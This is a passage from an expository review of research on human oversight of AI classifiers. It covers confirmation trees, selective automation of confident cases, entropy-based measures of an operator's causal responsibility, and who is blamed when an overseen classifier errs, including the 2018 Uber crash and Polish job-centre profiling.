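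The researchers also asked participants how much they enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the designs significantly increased the share of completely correct answers (ingredient and replacement) only among participants who enjoy such work. But both groups became much better at picking the ingredient, so this inequality may matter less for simple classification.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

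A person who judges first and then sees the output still has to decide whether to trust it. The hybrid confirmation tree gives that decision to someone else, who doesn't know what the machine's answer was. It works as follows:

1. A person and the classifier each classify the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person classifies the case without seeing the machine's answer, and the majority wins.

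With two categories, the second person's answer always decides the case, because it must match one of the first two answers. The first step resembles consent given without seeing the classifier's choice, since that choice can take effect only if at least one person independently makes the same one.

The earlier break-even condition shows why the tree could work. Suppose people working alone are right with probability u, and everyone's mistakes are unrelated. The tree overturns a wrong output only if both people are right, so h = u². It overturns a right output only if both people are wrong, so f = (1 − u)². The tree is therefore more accurate than the classifier if

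u²/(1 − u)² > a/(1 − a)

In the earlier example of a 90% accurate program and 80% accurate doctors, the left side is 16 and the right side is 9, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92.8%. A single doctor who overrode the program at every disagreement would reduce it to 80%.

In practice, mistakes are usually related because some cases, such as blurred images, are hard for everyone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues therefore tested the tree on real judgments in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), using ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. For each case, the researchers combined the machine's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had worked without it. They then compared the accuracy of these combined answers with that of people who had received the machine's advice.

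The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points. However, no operators made their judgments as part of a tree. Real operators might take less care if they knew that a machine and perhaps a colleague would also judge the case.

### Why the tree did better than advice

The tree was correct about 10 percentage points more often than advised people when the machine was right, but about 12 points less often when the machine was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the machines were right 77% of the time. An organisation that mainly wants to catch a classifier's errors would still be worse off with the tree.

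The two methods differed in how they resolved disagreements:

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Advised people ended up right | Second person in the tree was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Machine wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly stuck to their own answers. In 100 cases, they would get 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements right. The tree would get about 21 right, as would someone who followed the machine every time. These figures are rounded averages, and the tree did better than the machine in some datasets and worse in others.

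Berger and colleagues explain the results with signal detection theory. They count accepting correct advice after a disagreement as a hit, and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. In their account, advised people did worse because they were poor at telling good advice from bad and accepted too little advice.

Going by the averages, the second reason seems to have mattered more. Advised people had a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, for a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.43. The second person in the tree sided with the machine in 71% of disagreements when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, for a sensitivity of about 0.48. The sensitivities are nearly the same, but the second person sided with the machine far more often. The calculation is rough because it pools very different tasks.

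The same model shows when advice would do better than the tree. Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept after a disagreement, and F the share of wrong advice. If mistakes are unrelated, advice is better when

(1 − u)a(H − u) > u(1 − a)(F − (1 − u))

The left side is what people gain by accepting correct advice more often than a second person would agree with it, and the right side is what they lose by also accepting more wrong advice. When the machine is much more accurate than people, they can satisfy this condition by accepting nearly all its advice, even if they cannot tell good advice from bad.

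One dataset on fake hotel reviews comes close to this situation. People alone were right 51% of the time and the machine 87%. Under the model, the tree would be about 70% accurate, worse than simply following the machine, because the second person is almost guessing.

Four of the datasets also included people who saw explanations of the machine's answers, in 16 versions. The tree did better than explained advice in 11 versions, about equally well in two and worse in three. Those three again involved the hotel reviews.

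The second person's skill also matters. Where the researchers could rank people by skill, the tree did better than advice when the second person was average or strong, whether the first judge was weak, average or strong. When the second person was weak, the tree did slightly worse than advice. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for disagreements, where their time would help most.

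### Separate judgments in four medical studies

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared changing the order of judgments with separating them, using the same tasks for both. Doctors and trainees looked for knee injuries in MRI scans, heart problems in electrocardiograms (ECGs), spinal fractures in X-rays, and bowel disease in endoscopy videos. The separated method was the confirmation tree, which the researchers again simulated from recorded judgments.

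| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| Machine alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Machine's answer shown first | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Person judged first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Separate judgments | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Separate judgments gave the best results in three of the four studies. In the ECG study, they were less accurate than the machine alone, as the break-even condition predicts for people who are right only 54% of the time. The formula for the tree gives accuracies of about 87%, 64%, 88% and 88% for the four studies. These are close to the simulated results except in endoscopy, where people and the machine may have made the same mistakes more often.

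In both studies that compared the two orders, people did worse when they judged first than when they saw the machine's answer first, by 7 points for MRI scans and 16 for ECGs. This is probably because people who had committed to an answer were reluctant to give it up, as the advised people in Berger and colleagues' datasets were. Judging first may therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance, which is undesirable when the machine is more accurate than the person.

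Cabitza and colleagues report that separate judgments were significantly better than every alternative for MRI scans and endoscopy. This is less certain than it sounds, because they calculated the margin of error for separate judgments from the number of simulation runs, which can be increased indefinitely without adding a doctor or a scan.

### Choosing which cases people see

In the tree, at least one person still judges every case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a method for deciding which cases need a person and what that person should see.

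The method requires a classifier with calibrated probabilities, so that among statements it rates as 70% likely to be true, about 70% are true. Call this probability x. If the classifier decides alone, it picks the likelier category and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The researchers then measure V(x), the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see x. The rule for automation follows directly:

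- If V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), automate the case.
- Otherwise, give it to a person.

The shape of V determines what to show on the remaining cases. Suppose people are right 73% of the time when they see a probability of 24%, and 79% of the time when they see 81%. If the two kinds of case are equally common, showing the exact probability gives an average accuracy of 76%. Hiding the difference by showing about 52% for both would lower accuracy to about 62%. When V curves upwards like this, showing the exact probability is best. If precise outputs made people much lazier, V could have a different shape and a vaguer display might be better.

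The method's main assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on why they received the case or how the display words the number. If this holds, the researchers can predict the accuracy of many designs from one set of measurements.

### A test with fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. The classifier was GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024, which had no internet access. Participants could look things up and earned more for accurate answers.

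In the first stage, 1,501 Americans judged 30 statements each and always saw GPT-4o's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% GPT-4o would have achieved alone. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five designs, and then tested all five on about 2,000 new people:

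| Who decides | What people see | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, every case | No output | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, every case | One of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, every case | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o if confident, otherwise people | Only the average for the cases they receive | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o if confident, otherwise people | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

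All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points. The best design was 2.6 points more accurate than full human review with the exact probability, and 1.6 points more accurate than GPT-4o alone. Both differences were statistically significant.

Once the confident cases were automated, showing people the exact probability on the remaining cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. An uncertain output gives people little they can use. An organisation could hide the classifier's suggestion on those cases with almost no loss of accuracy, and doing so would also prevent operators from anchoring on it.

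People underused the AI's confident outputs mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting any distrust of the AI. They note that an earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern, so this result may not apply to professionals.

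### What a better classifier changes

Because V describes people rather than the classifier, the researchers could estimate what would happen with a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it had internet access. The best design would send people 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people saw Sol's probability and decided every case themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

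These figures are predictions, since no participants worked with Sol. The true benefit of human help may be even smaller, because when the researchers examined 20 statements that Sol had supposedly misclassified, they found that 12 had wrong or ambiguous labels.

The method treats all mistakes as equally bad in this experiment, and it depends on the classifier's confidence being trustworthy. If a scanner's probabilities were calibrated on ordinary luggage and smugglers then changed how they packed knives, the scanner could confidently pass dangerous bags, and no officer would see them. The organisation would have to keep checking the probabilities against the true contents of some bags, including bags it would normally leave to the scanner.

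### Human judgments per 1,000 cases

Suppose a classifier is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, people alone are right 80% of the time, and the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A person and the classifier then disagree in 26% of cases. Suppose also that the classifier has high confidence in 800 cases, of which it gets 776 right, and low confidence in the other 200, of which it gets 124 right. The table's figures for full review assume the operator from the earlier example, who corrects half of the classifier's errors and wrongly changes one in 20 of its correct outputs.

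| Method | Human judgments | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 900 |
| Full review of its outputs | 1,000 | 905 |
| Confirmation tree | 1,260 | 928 |
| People decide the 200 doubtful cases | 200 | 936 |
| Confirmation tree for the 200 doubtful cases | 286 | 944 |

For 1,000 cases, a judge-first design needs 2,000 judgments if the operator answers every case twice, or 1,260 if the operator answers again only after a disagreement. The tree also needs 1,260, because a second person looks at 260 of the cases. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the tree needed between 1.20 and 1.49 judgments per case. The last row of the table combines two methods that researchers have tested only separately.

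The number of judgments is only a rough measure of labour. Agarwal and colleagues' participants spent about 8% longer on a statement when they saw no classifier output. Selective automation saved far more time than this added. Average human time per statement, including the automated ones, fell from about 45 seconds to 20 when people saw the exact probability on the statements left to them, and to 16 when they did not.

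The example probably overstates the benefit of selective automation, because it assumes that people find the doubtful cases no harder than the others. If they were right on only 65% of those cases, the total would fall from 936 to 906, about the same as with full review, though people would make only a fifth as many judgments.

Selective automation also leaves the classifier's 24 confident errors uncorrected. Full review would correct about 12 of them and the tree about 15, but both would introduce more errors among the confident cases than they fixed. If the 24 errors were bags with knives in them, catching some of them could justify the added errors. An airport could also keep selective automation but require much higher confidence before a "clear" bag skips review, and hire more officers to check the rest.

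## How much of the outcome does the operator determine?

An operator who nearly always follows a classifier determines little of the outcome, whatever their formal powers. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a way to calculate the operator's causal responsibility, the share of the outcome that the operator's own choices determine. This differs from blame and from the duties an organisation assigns to the operator (role responsibility). The calculation is most informative when the result is close to zero, because a high score can mean that operators correct the classifier's errors or that they add their own.

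### The uncertainty that the machine leaves open

The model uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is easier to predict and has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, while a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. If the possible values of X have probabilities p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

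Conditional entropy, written H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average for someone who knows Y.

Let Z be the action finally taken. The machine's states are its readings of the environment (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis of them (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). Douer and Meyer define the operator's causal responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The score is 0 if the machine's states settle the action completely, and 1 if the action is statistically independent of them.

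The formula becomes simpler for a classifier whose operator has the final word. If Y is the classifier's output and X is the operator's decision, then

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the output and the decision taken together.

### Five operators and one classifier

Suppose a classifier marks half of all cases "dangerous" and half "clear", and is right 90% of the time for each label. An operator who approves everything scores 0, because the classifier's output alone determines the decision.

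Another operator reverses one output in ten at random. Someone who knows the output can predict the decision 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Without the output, the two decisions are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. This operator scores 0.47.

| What the operator does | Score | Accuracy of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every output | 0 | 90% |
| Reverses 10% of outputs at random | 0.47 | 82% |
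| Reverses exactly the 10% that are wrong | 0.47 | 100% |
| Reverses every output | 0 | 10% |
| Ignores the output and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |

The two operators who scored 0.47 each changed 10% of the decisions, so the score is not the percentage of decisions changed. Entropy rises steeply at low reversal rates, so an operator who reverses just 1% of outputs at random scores 0.08.

The operator who reverses the classifier's outputs at random has the same score as the one who corrects every error, but makes the decisions less accurate than the classifier's alone. The operator who reverses every output scores 0 because the output still predicts each decision perfectly, even though that operator has, in the ordinary sense, determined every outcome.

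Douer and Meyer assume that there is no "internal noise or blockage of information within the combined system", so they attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the human. When they calculate how much responsibility an operator should have, they assume a rational operator who departs from the machine only for a good reason, which rules out random reversals. But when they calculate the responsibility score from people's actual behaviour, a careless slip raises it as much as a considered correction. They therefore also report the sensitivity (d′) that person and machine achieve together, which would show the harm done by an operator who reversed the machine's decisions at random.

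A measure of causation can reasonably count random reversals, since the operator did cause those errors. Counting them becomes a problem if a regulator treats the score as a measure of useful oversight. Douer and Meyer suggest using the score to judge whether human control is "meaningful", reasoning that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. A score near zero is then evidence against meaningful control, but a high score is only weak evidence for it, because an agency required to reach 0.4 could do so by telling its staff to reverse outputs at random.

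The score can also understate what an operator does. Suppose an operator never sees the output, judges every case alone and is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the classifier's. The two agree in 82% of cases, so the operator scores 0.68, even though the classifier had no influence. Douer and Meyer describe the score as the operator's "unique" share, which fits this result better than "causal" does, because the formula doesn't count the operator's contribution when both would have reached the same answer.

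### Authority without influence

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies what it detects as a target or not, and compare a consent version with a veto version. The operator gets the same score in both because the operator weighs the same information and makes the final decision. The versions differ only in whether the operator must act to approve the proposed action or to block it. The score would also be the same under a suggestion arrangement if the operator made the same decisions.

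Baum and Laux's argument that the operator's role changes in kind between consent and veto seems to conflict with this only because they classify the operator's position in the process, while the causal responsibility score measures the operator's influence on the results. An officer who confirms hundreds of bags an hour without looking is in the loop under their classification, despite having a causal responsibility of zero.

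An older measure, by Chockler and Halpern, gives the opposite result for that officer. As Douer and Meyer describe it, a person's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed for that person's choice to make a difference. Under consent, the officer could have stopped each search by refusing, so N is 0 and the officer is fully responsible for each search. The same holds for an operator who could have vetoed an action in time. The results differ because Chockler and Halpern's measure depends on whether the officer could have changed the outcome of a single case, whereas the entropy score depends on how the officer uses that power across many cases.

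According to the model, a rational operator's share depends mainly on their ability relative to the machine's. In Douer and Meyer's example, 20% of detected objects are targets, and the operator and the machine each have information the other lacks. The operator's share is below 20% if the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and close to zero if it is more than three times as high. When the two are equally able, the share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor. It is higher when both are poor because a poor classifier adds little to what the operator can see.

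When a machine outperforms the operator, the operator determines more of the outcome if the two weigh errors differently. If the machine readily fires on doubtful objects and the operator cares much more about sparing civilians, the operator learns less from its label "target". With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, a large difference in how the two weighed errors raised the operator's share of the outcome from under 10% to 40–50%.

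### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory inspectors and decided from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items were taller on average, but their heights overlapped with those of good items. A red or green square showed a classifier's output. Forty percent of the items were defective, and students lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting a good one.

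In the first experiment, the researchers gave 30 students heights that overlapped a lot (d′ = 1) and gave another 30 students heights that were easier to tell apart (d′ = 2.3). Every student worked with both a weak classifier that was right 69% of the time and an accurate one that was right 87% of the time. They had 50 practice trials with each classifier before the 50 that counted. The students also rated their own contribution from 1 to 7 on three questions, mostly about how much they had relied on the classifier.

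| Students | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were roughly right except when weak students used the accurate classifier. Those students should have followed it almost always, but they kept nearly half of the influence over the outcome. Together with the classifier they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone. With balanced thresholds, that corresponds to a fall in accuracy from about 87% to 84%, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the classifier. Douer and Meyer attribute this under-reliance to overconfidence. Some of the students' measured influence may also have come from inconsistency, since the measure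 rises when people judge the same evidence differently from one trial to the next.

The second experiment gave 30 new students the harder rectangles and two classifiers, both with a sensitivity of 2.3. One had a balanced threshold. The other marked 99.6% of the defective items but also 65% of the good ones, so its red squares were right only about half the time and its green squares 99% of the time. The students' predicted share of responsibility was 12% with the balanced classifier and 73% with the other, and their measured share was 43% and 85%. As the model predicts, the students took on more responsibility when the classifier's threshold didn't suit them, but they again relied too little on the balanced classifier.

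With the classifier that raised many false alarms, the students handled red squares almost optimally but wrongly kept second-guessing the green ones. Airport officers who learn to doubt a scanner's frequent alarms might also start to doubt its "clear" signals, which deserve more trust.

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares, but it is based on only six averages, and for two of them the prediction was more than 30 percentage points too low. The model ranked the conditions well but predicted poorly how much influence weak operators would keep over a strong classifier.

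The students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured shares. In a statistical analysis, however, their opinion of the classifier mattered more to those ratings than their actual contribution did. An operator who wrongly believes a classifier is excellent might therefore feel uninvolved even while overriding it often.

Participants also rated whether a person using the classifier "remains responsible for the classification process". Weak students with the accurate classifier gave an average rating of 4.3, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Douer and Meyer put both sets of answers on a common scale and concluded that people judge themselves and others alike. The questions differ too much to show this, because someone can think that a person contributes little but is still responsible.

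### Actors and observers

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, asked both members of 30 pairs of engineering students the same questions about one of them. That student (the actor) did the inspection task with the harder rectangles, while the other (the observer) sat behind and watched the items, the classifier's signals and the results.

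| | Weak classifier | Accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's predicted share | 69% | 12% |
| Actor's measured share | 81% | 49% |
| Actor's contribution, rated by actors | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Actor's contribution, rated by observers | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Compared with actors, observers rated responsibility slightly lower with the weak classifier and higher with the accurate one, so their ratings differed less between the two. At the end, actors said they had relied much more on the accurate classifier, while observers thought the difference was slight. An observer can see that a decision matches the classifier's signal, but not whether the actor would have made the same decision without it.

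The actors also showed a bias, rating their own ability higher (4.3) than the weak classifier's (3.6 to 3.7) even though the two were equally sensitive. Observers who saw the weak classifier first rated it higher (5.0) than the actor (4.4), but that difference was not statistically significant.

The observers were fellow students with nothing at stake. A manager who has just lost money might judge an operator quite differently.

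### A false alert in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. A sensor on each of 30 milk containers signals when the container is empty, and the control-room operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. Sometimes a sensor short-circuits and signals that a full container is empty. If the operator starts the flush, the detergent ruins the milk. The sensor is a two-category classifier, and this is a consent arrangement because nothing happens until the operator responds.

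Each container runs empty about 4.8 times a day, while a false alert occurs about once a month in the whole factory, so 99.975% of alerts are true. The operators estimated that, from memory alone, they could tell correctly 90% of the time whether a container was empty. Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to check one that turns out to be empty delays production by 15 minutes, which costs about 750 shekels.

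Suppose an alert arrives and the operator thinks the container is still full. The alert is so reliable that the container is still empty with a probability of 99.775%. The expected costs are

flush: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels

inspect: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

The operator should therefore always flush. The alert then completely determines the action, so H(X | Y) and the operator's causal responsibility are both zero.

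The researchers gave five staff members a questionnaire describing three incidents. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among the five assigned the operator in the incident little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor held that operator fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave ratings similar to the supervisor's. In the second incident, the loss was 2,000 shekels and the alert came at a more plausible time. The supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief assigned only partial responsibility, while the production worker's rating stayed the same.

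In the third incident, the operator doubted an alert, went to look and found the container empty. Most of the staff approved of the check, although it was a mistake by the model's calculation, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker held the operator responsible for the delay. The operator could therefore be held responsible whether they trusted the alert or questioned it.

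Douer and colleagues compare these ratings to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their situation. They acknowledge that answers from five people are anecdotal. The staff also knew how each incident had ended, which may have made the right choice look more obvious than it was.

The critics may have been right that the operator in the first incident should have asked the supervisor, who was out of the control room. The supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full one lasts about four hours, so anyone who knew this would have been almost certain that the alert was false. The score of zero depends on the calculation's assumptions that the operator can only flush or inspect, and that everything the operator might know can be represented as a memory that is right 90% of the time.

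Asking every time, however, would have made little sense as a policy. The factory has about 3,900 alerts for each false one. Even if a call always exposed the fault, it would have to cost less than about 1.30 shekels to be worthwhile. The operator's habit was sound, although a display showing when someone last filled each container might have prevented the loss at almost no cost.

### Judging a single decision

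The entropy score describes an average over many decisions, so it can't show how much an operator contributed to any one of them. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events in which the operator made the final choice.

The first measure is the operator's share of the information. It compares the probabilities that a rational operator would reach from the classifier's output alone, from their own observation alone, and from both together. The operator's share is larger when the combined judgement is closer to the one based on their own observation. In one example, the classifier reports a signal, which by itself makes a signal 72% likely. The operator's own observation by itself makes it 1% likely. Together they make it 8% likely, and the operator's share of the information is 79%, even though the classifier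 is more sensitive than the operator.

The second measure, which they call reasonability, compares the chosen action with the best one available, given what the operator knew:

reasonability = e^(expected value of the chosen action) / e^(expected value of the best action)

Rejecting the signal has an expected value of 7.6 points and accepting it has an expected value of −8.4, so rejecting scores 1 and accepting scores almost 0. An operator who rejects the signal has acted reasonably even if it turns out to be real.

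Reasonability depends on the units. If one point in the example became a tenth of a point, the expected values would be 0.76 and −0.84, and accepting would score about 0.2 instead of almost 0. The decision and the evidence would be the same, so an investigator should not read much into intermediate scores unless there is a good reason for the scale.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask whether the error would also have happened if a person had decided alone, rather than using entropy. They consider a system that decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They hold the human responsible only if the case was flagged and a person alone would also have been wrong. They assign responsibility for all other errors to the AI and whoever designed the flagging. By these definitions, an operator who gives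 up a correct judgement because of a wrong output has no responsibility for the error. However, Qi and colleagues don't discuss such cases, and their explanation covers only errors that the AI failed to flag.

### Changing behaviour and short countdowns

The entropy model assumes that the cases and the behaviour of the operator and machine do not change over time. But earlier sections described operators who drifted towards following signals unchecked and approved more dangerous commands as a session wore on. With the earlier example of a classifier whose outputs are equally frequent, an operator who reverses 10% of them in the morning and none in the afternoon has a score of about 0.29 for the whole day, which is too low for the morning and too high for the afternoon. Douer and Meyer recommend calculating the score separately for different periods, but each period then needs enough cases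 for a reliable estimate.

The predicted scores also assume that operators know their own ability and the machine's, and combine the evidence perfectly. The weak students fell far short of this even though they learned after every trial whether they were right. Many operators get no such feedback, and they may make the opposite error of keeping too little influence.

The model leaves out time, which matters most for veto arrangements. The simple formula assumes that the operator's decision is the final action. Under a veto, this assumption fails when the countdown ends before the operator has decided, or when the veto comes too late. The general formula still works if an organisation applies it to what the system did. Suppose an operator would reverse 10% of the outputs they look at, but has time for only a fifth of the cases. Only 2% of all outputs are then reversed, and the score falls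 from 0.47 to 0.14.

Even then, a score of zero could mean either that the operator had checked each case and agreed or that they had left the room. The model gives an operator the same share under consent and veto because it leaves out time, so this result is not evidence that the shares are equal in practice. In 2018, Douer and Meyer proposed extending the model to include the time needed for a decision and the rate at which people can process information, and in 2023 they still listed this as future work.

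## Who is held responsible when an overseen classifier errs?

Most onlookers blame an operator who could have stopped a classifier's error, and some blame an operator who could not. European law, however, places its main duties on the companies that supply and use the classifier. Blame and legal duty need not match the operator's sense of agency (the feeling of having caused an outcome) or calculated share of the outcome.

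### Whom onlookers blame

In December 2018, researchers gave 799 students at a Swiss university descriptions of four possible crimes. A train derailed and killed five people, a badly parked car blocked a fire exit, a pregnant woman died after a hospital misjudged how urgent her case was, and a telecom company's chat service insulted a customer. Nobody in the stories meant any harm. The students ticked every party they considered criminally responsible, and could tick none.

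Each story had four versions, which differed in how much the technology did. The table describes the versions of the train story and gives the average number of parties that students held responsible across all four stories.

| Version | What happened on the train | Parties held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No technology | The driver was inattentive | 1.12 |
| Supporting technology | The autopilot made a mistake, and the driver should have been monitoring it but did not step in on time | 1.63 |
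| High automation | A wrongly programmed autopilot made the mistake, and the driver could not have stepped in | 1.48 |
| Self-learning technology | As above, but the autopilot had developed further using data it collected | 1.41 |

With supporting technology, 80.5% of students held the user responsible, but with high automation only 26.8% did. Blame moved mainly to organisations. With high automation, 48.4% held the software company responsible, and with self-learning technology, 40.9% blamed the institution that introduced the system. No more than 7.2% blamed the machine in any version. The share who blamed nobody rose from 6.2% with supporting technology to 12.2% with self-learning technology.

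The large drop in blame for the user is weak evidence about the choice between suggestion, consent and veto. An operator can prevent the error under all three, so they resemble the supporting technology, whereas the train driver in the high-automation version had no veto. That version also mentioned a programming mistake, which gave students another reason to blame someone else.

The students' average age was about 20, and most had never taken a course in criminal law. They chose whom to punish but not how severely, so a student who ticked both the driver and the software company might have considered one far guiltier than the other. Courts might also be unable to follow the students' answers, because Swiss criminal law holds companies liable only in limited circumstances.

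### Approving an error and failing to stop one

Nobody appears to have tested whether people blame an operator more for approving a wrong output than for failing to veto the same output. The Swiss survey included a driver who failed to override an autopilot before a fatal derailment and another who followed an app's bad parking advice and blocked a fire exit, but these cases differ in too many other ways to answer the question.

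People often judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) describes a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when his opponent orders it. Many participants considered the recommendation worse, although the player wanted the same result both times.

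If this carries over to classifiers, an operator who pressed "approve" would receive more blame than one who let a countdown run out. An organisation could then protect its staff from blame by switching from consent to veto, without preventing any errors. But it may not carry over, because the tennis player intends harm, while an operator who misses a veto is usually inattentive or overloaded. It is also an operator's job to step in, as it is a lifeguard's, and few people would excuse a lifeguard for doing nothing.

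An experiment could settle this by varying whether the operator pressed a button or stayed silent, while keeping the wrong label, the evidence on the screen and the harm the same. It should also vary whether the operator had looked at the case, because participants might otherwise assume that a silent operator was absent and blame the operator for being absent instead.

### Feeling in control

Psychologists measure the sense of agency mainly by asking people how much control they felt or by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its result. People tend to underestimate this interval when the action was their own, an effect called intentional binding.

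In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) measured binding and participants' ratings of their own control while they supervised a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. Binding weakened as the autopilot did more, and it was related to the ratings. Automation can evidently make people feel less in control of what happens.

It is less clear what binding measures. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki, Lush and colleagues found a similar effect when people merely watched a virtual hand press a button. The shortened interval may therefore reflect a belief that one event caused another, whoever did it. The method also suits consent better than veto, because an operator who lets an output stand under a veto arrangement takes no action from which to time the result.

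In Douer and Meyer's study, students' ratings depended more on their opinion of the classifier than on what they actually contributed. An operator's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence of actual control, and operators who feel detached have a poor excuse for their errors. Feeling responsible may still matter in practice, since people who felt relieved of responsibility made more errors in Skitka's experiment.

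### The moral crumple zone

Elish, a researcher who studies the social effects of technology, argued in 2019 that a human overseer can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, such an overseer takes the blame for a failure and protects the technology. The overseer has little control over what the machine does, but is formally in charge and is the person nearest to the accident. Once the overseer has taken the blame, the organisation has less reason to repair the system, and the same failure can happen again.

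Elish also objects to the role itself. She argues, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute and that such a handover makes their performance worse. An organisation that relies on this handover is giving the operator a task it should expect them to fail.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which a classification error led to a death. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel and could brake or steer at any time, so this was a veto arrangement. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything from the operator.

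| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator starts looking down |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The car classifies the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 | The car first predicts a collision |
| 0.2 | The car warns the operator |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

Nobody could have prevented the collision by reacting to the warning. But the operator, who was allegedly watching a video, might have seen the pedestrian earlier by watching the road. This makes the case less clear-cut than Elish's argument suggests, because the operator did fail, even though Uber had designed a job in which such a failure was likely.

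Prosecutors charged only the operator, an Uber employee, although investigators had also criticised the company's safety culture. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's relatives within weeks, so Chiodo and colleagues' conclusion that the law did not hold the company accountable in any form is too strong.

The Swiss survey partly supports Elish's argument. About a quarter of the students held the user criminally responsible in versions where the technology had taken over direct control. But more blamed the organisations behind the technology, so onlookers do not automatically blame the nearest person.

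### The case for a named person

Removing the nominal overseer, one possible response to Elish, could leave the people affected by an error worse off. An applicant whose loan a classifier has wrongly rejected needs a person who can review the case, hear their side and reverse the decision. The classifier can't answer for its mistakes, and its supplier, its programmers and the bank may each blame one of the others. A named official at least gives the applicant someone to contact first.

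This argument holds only if the official has real authority. The EDPS describes a program that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A job seeker could have met the responsible adviser in person and still had no effective way to correct a mistake.

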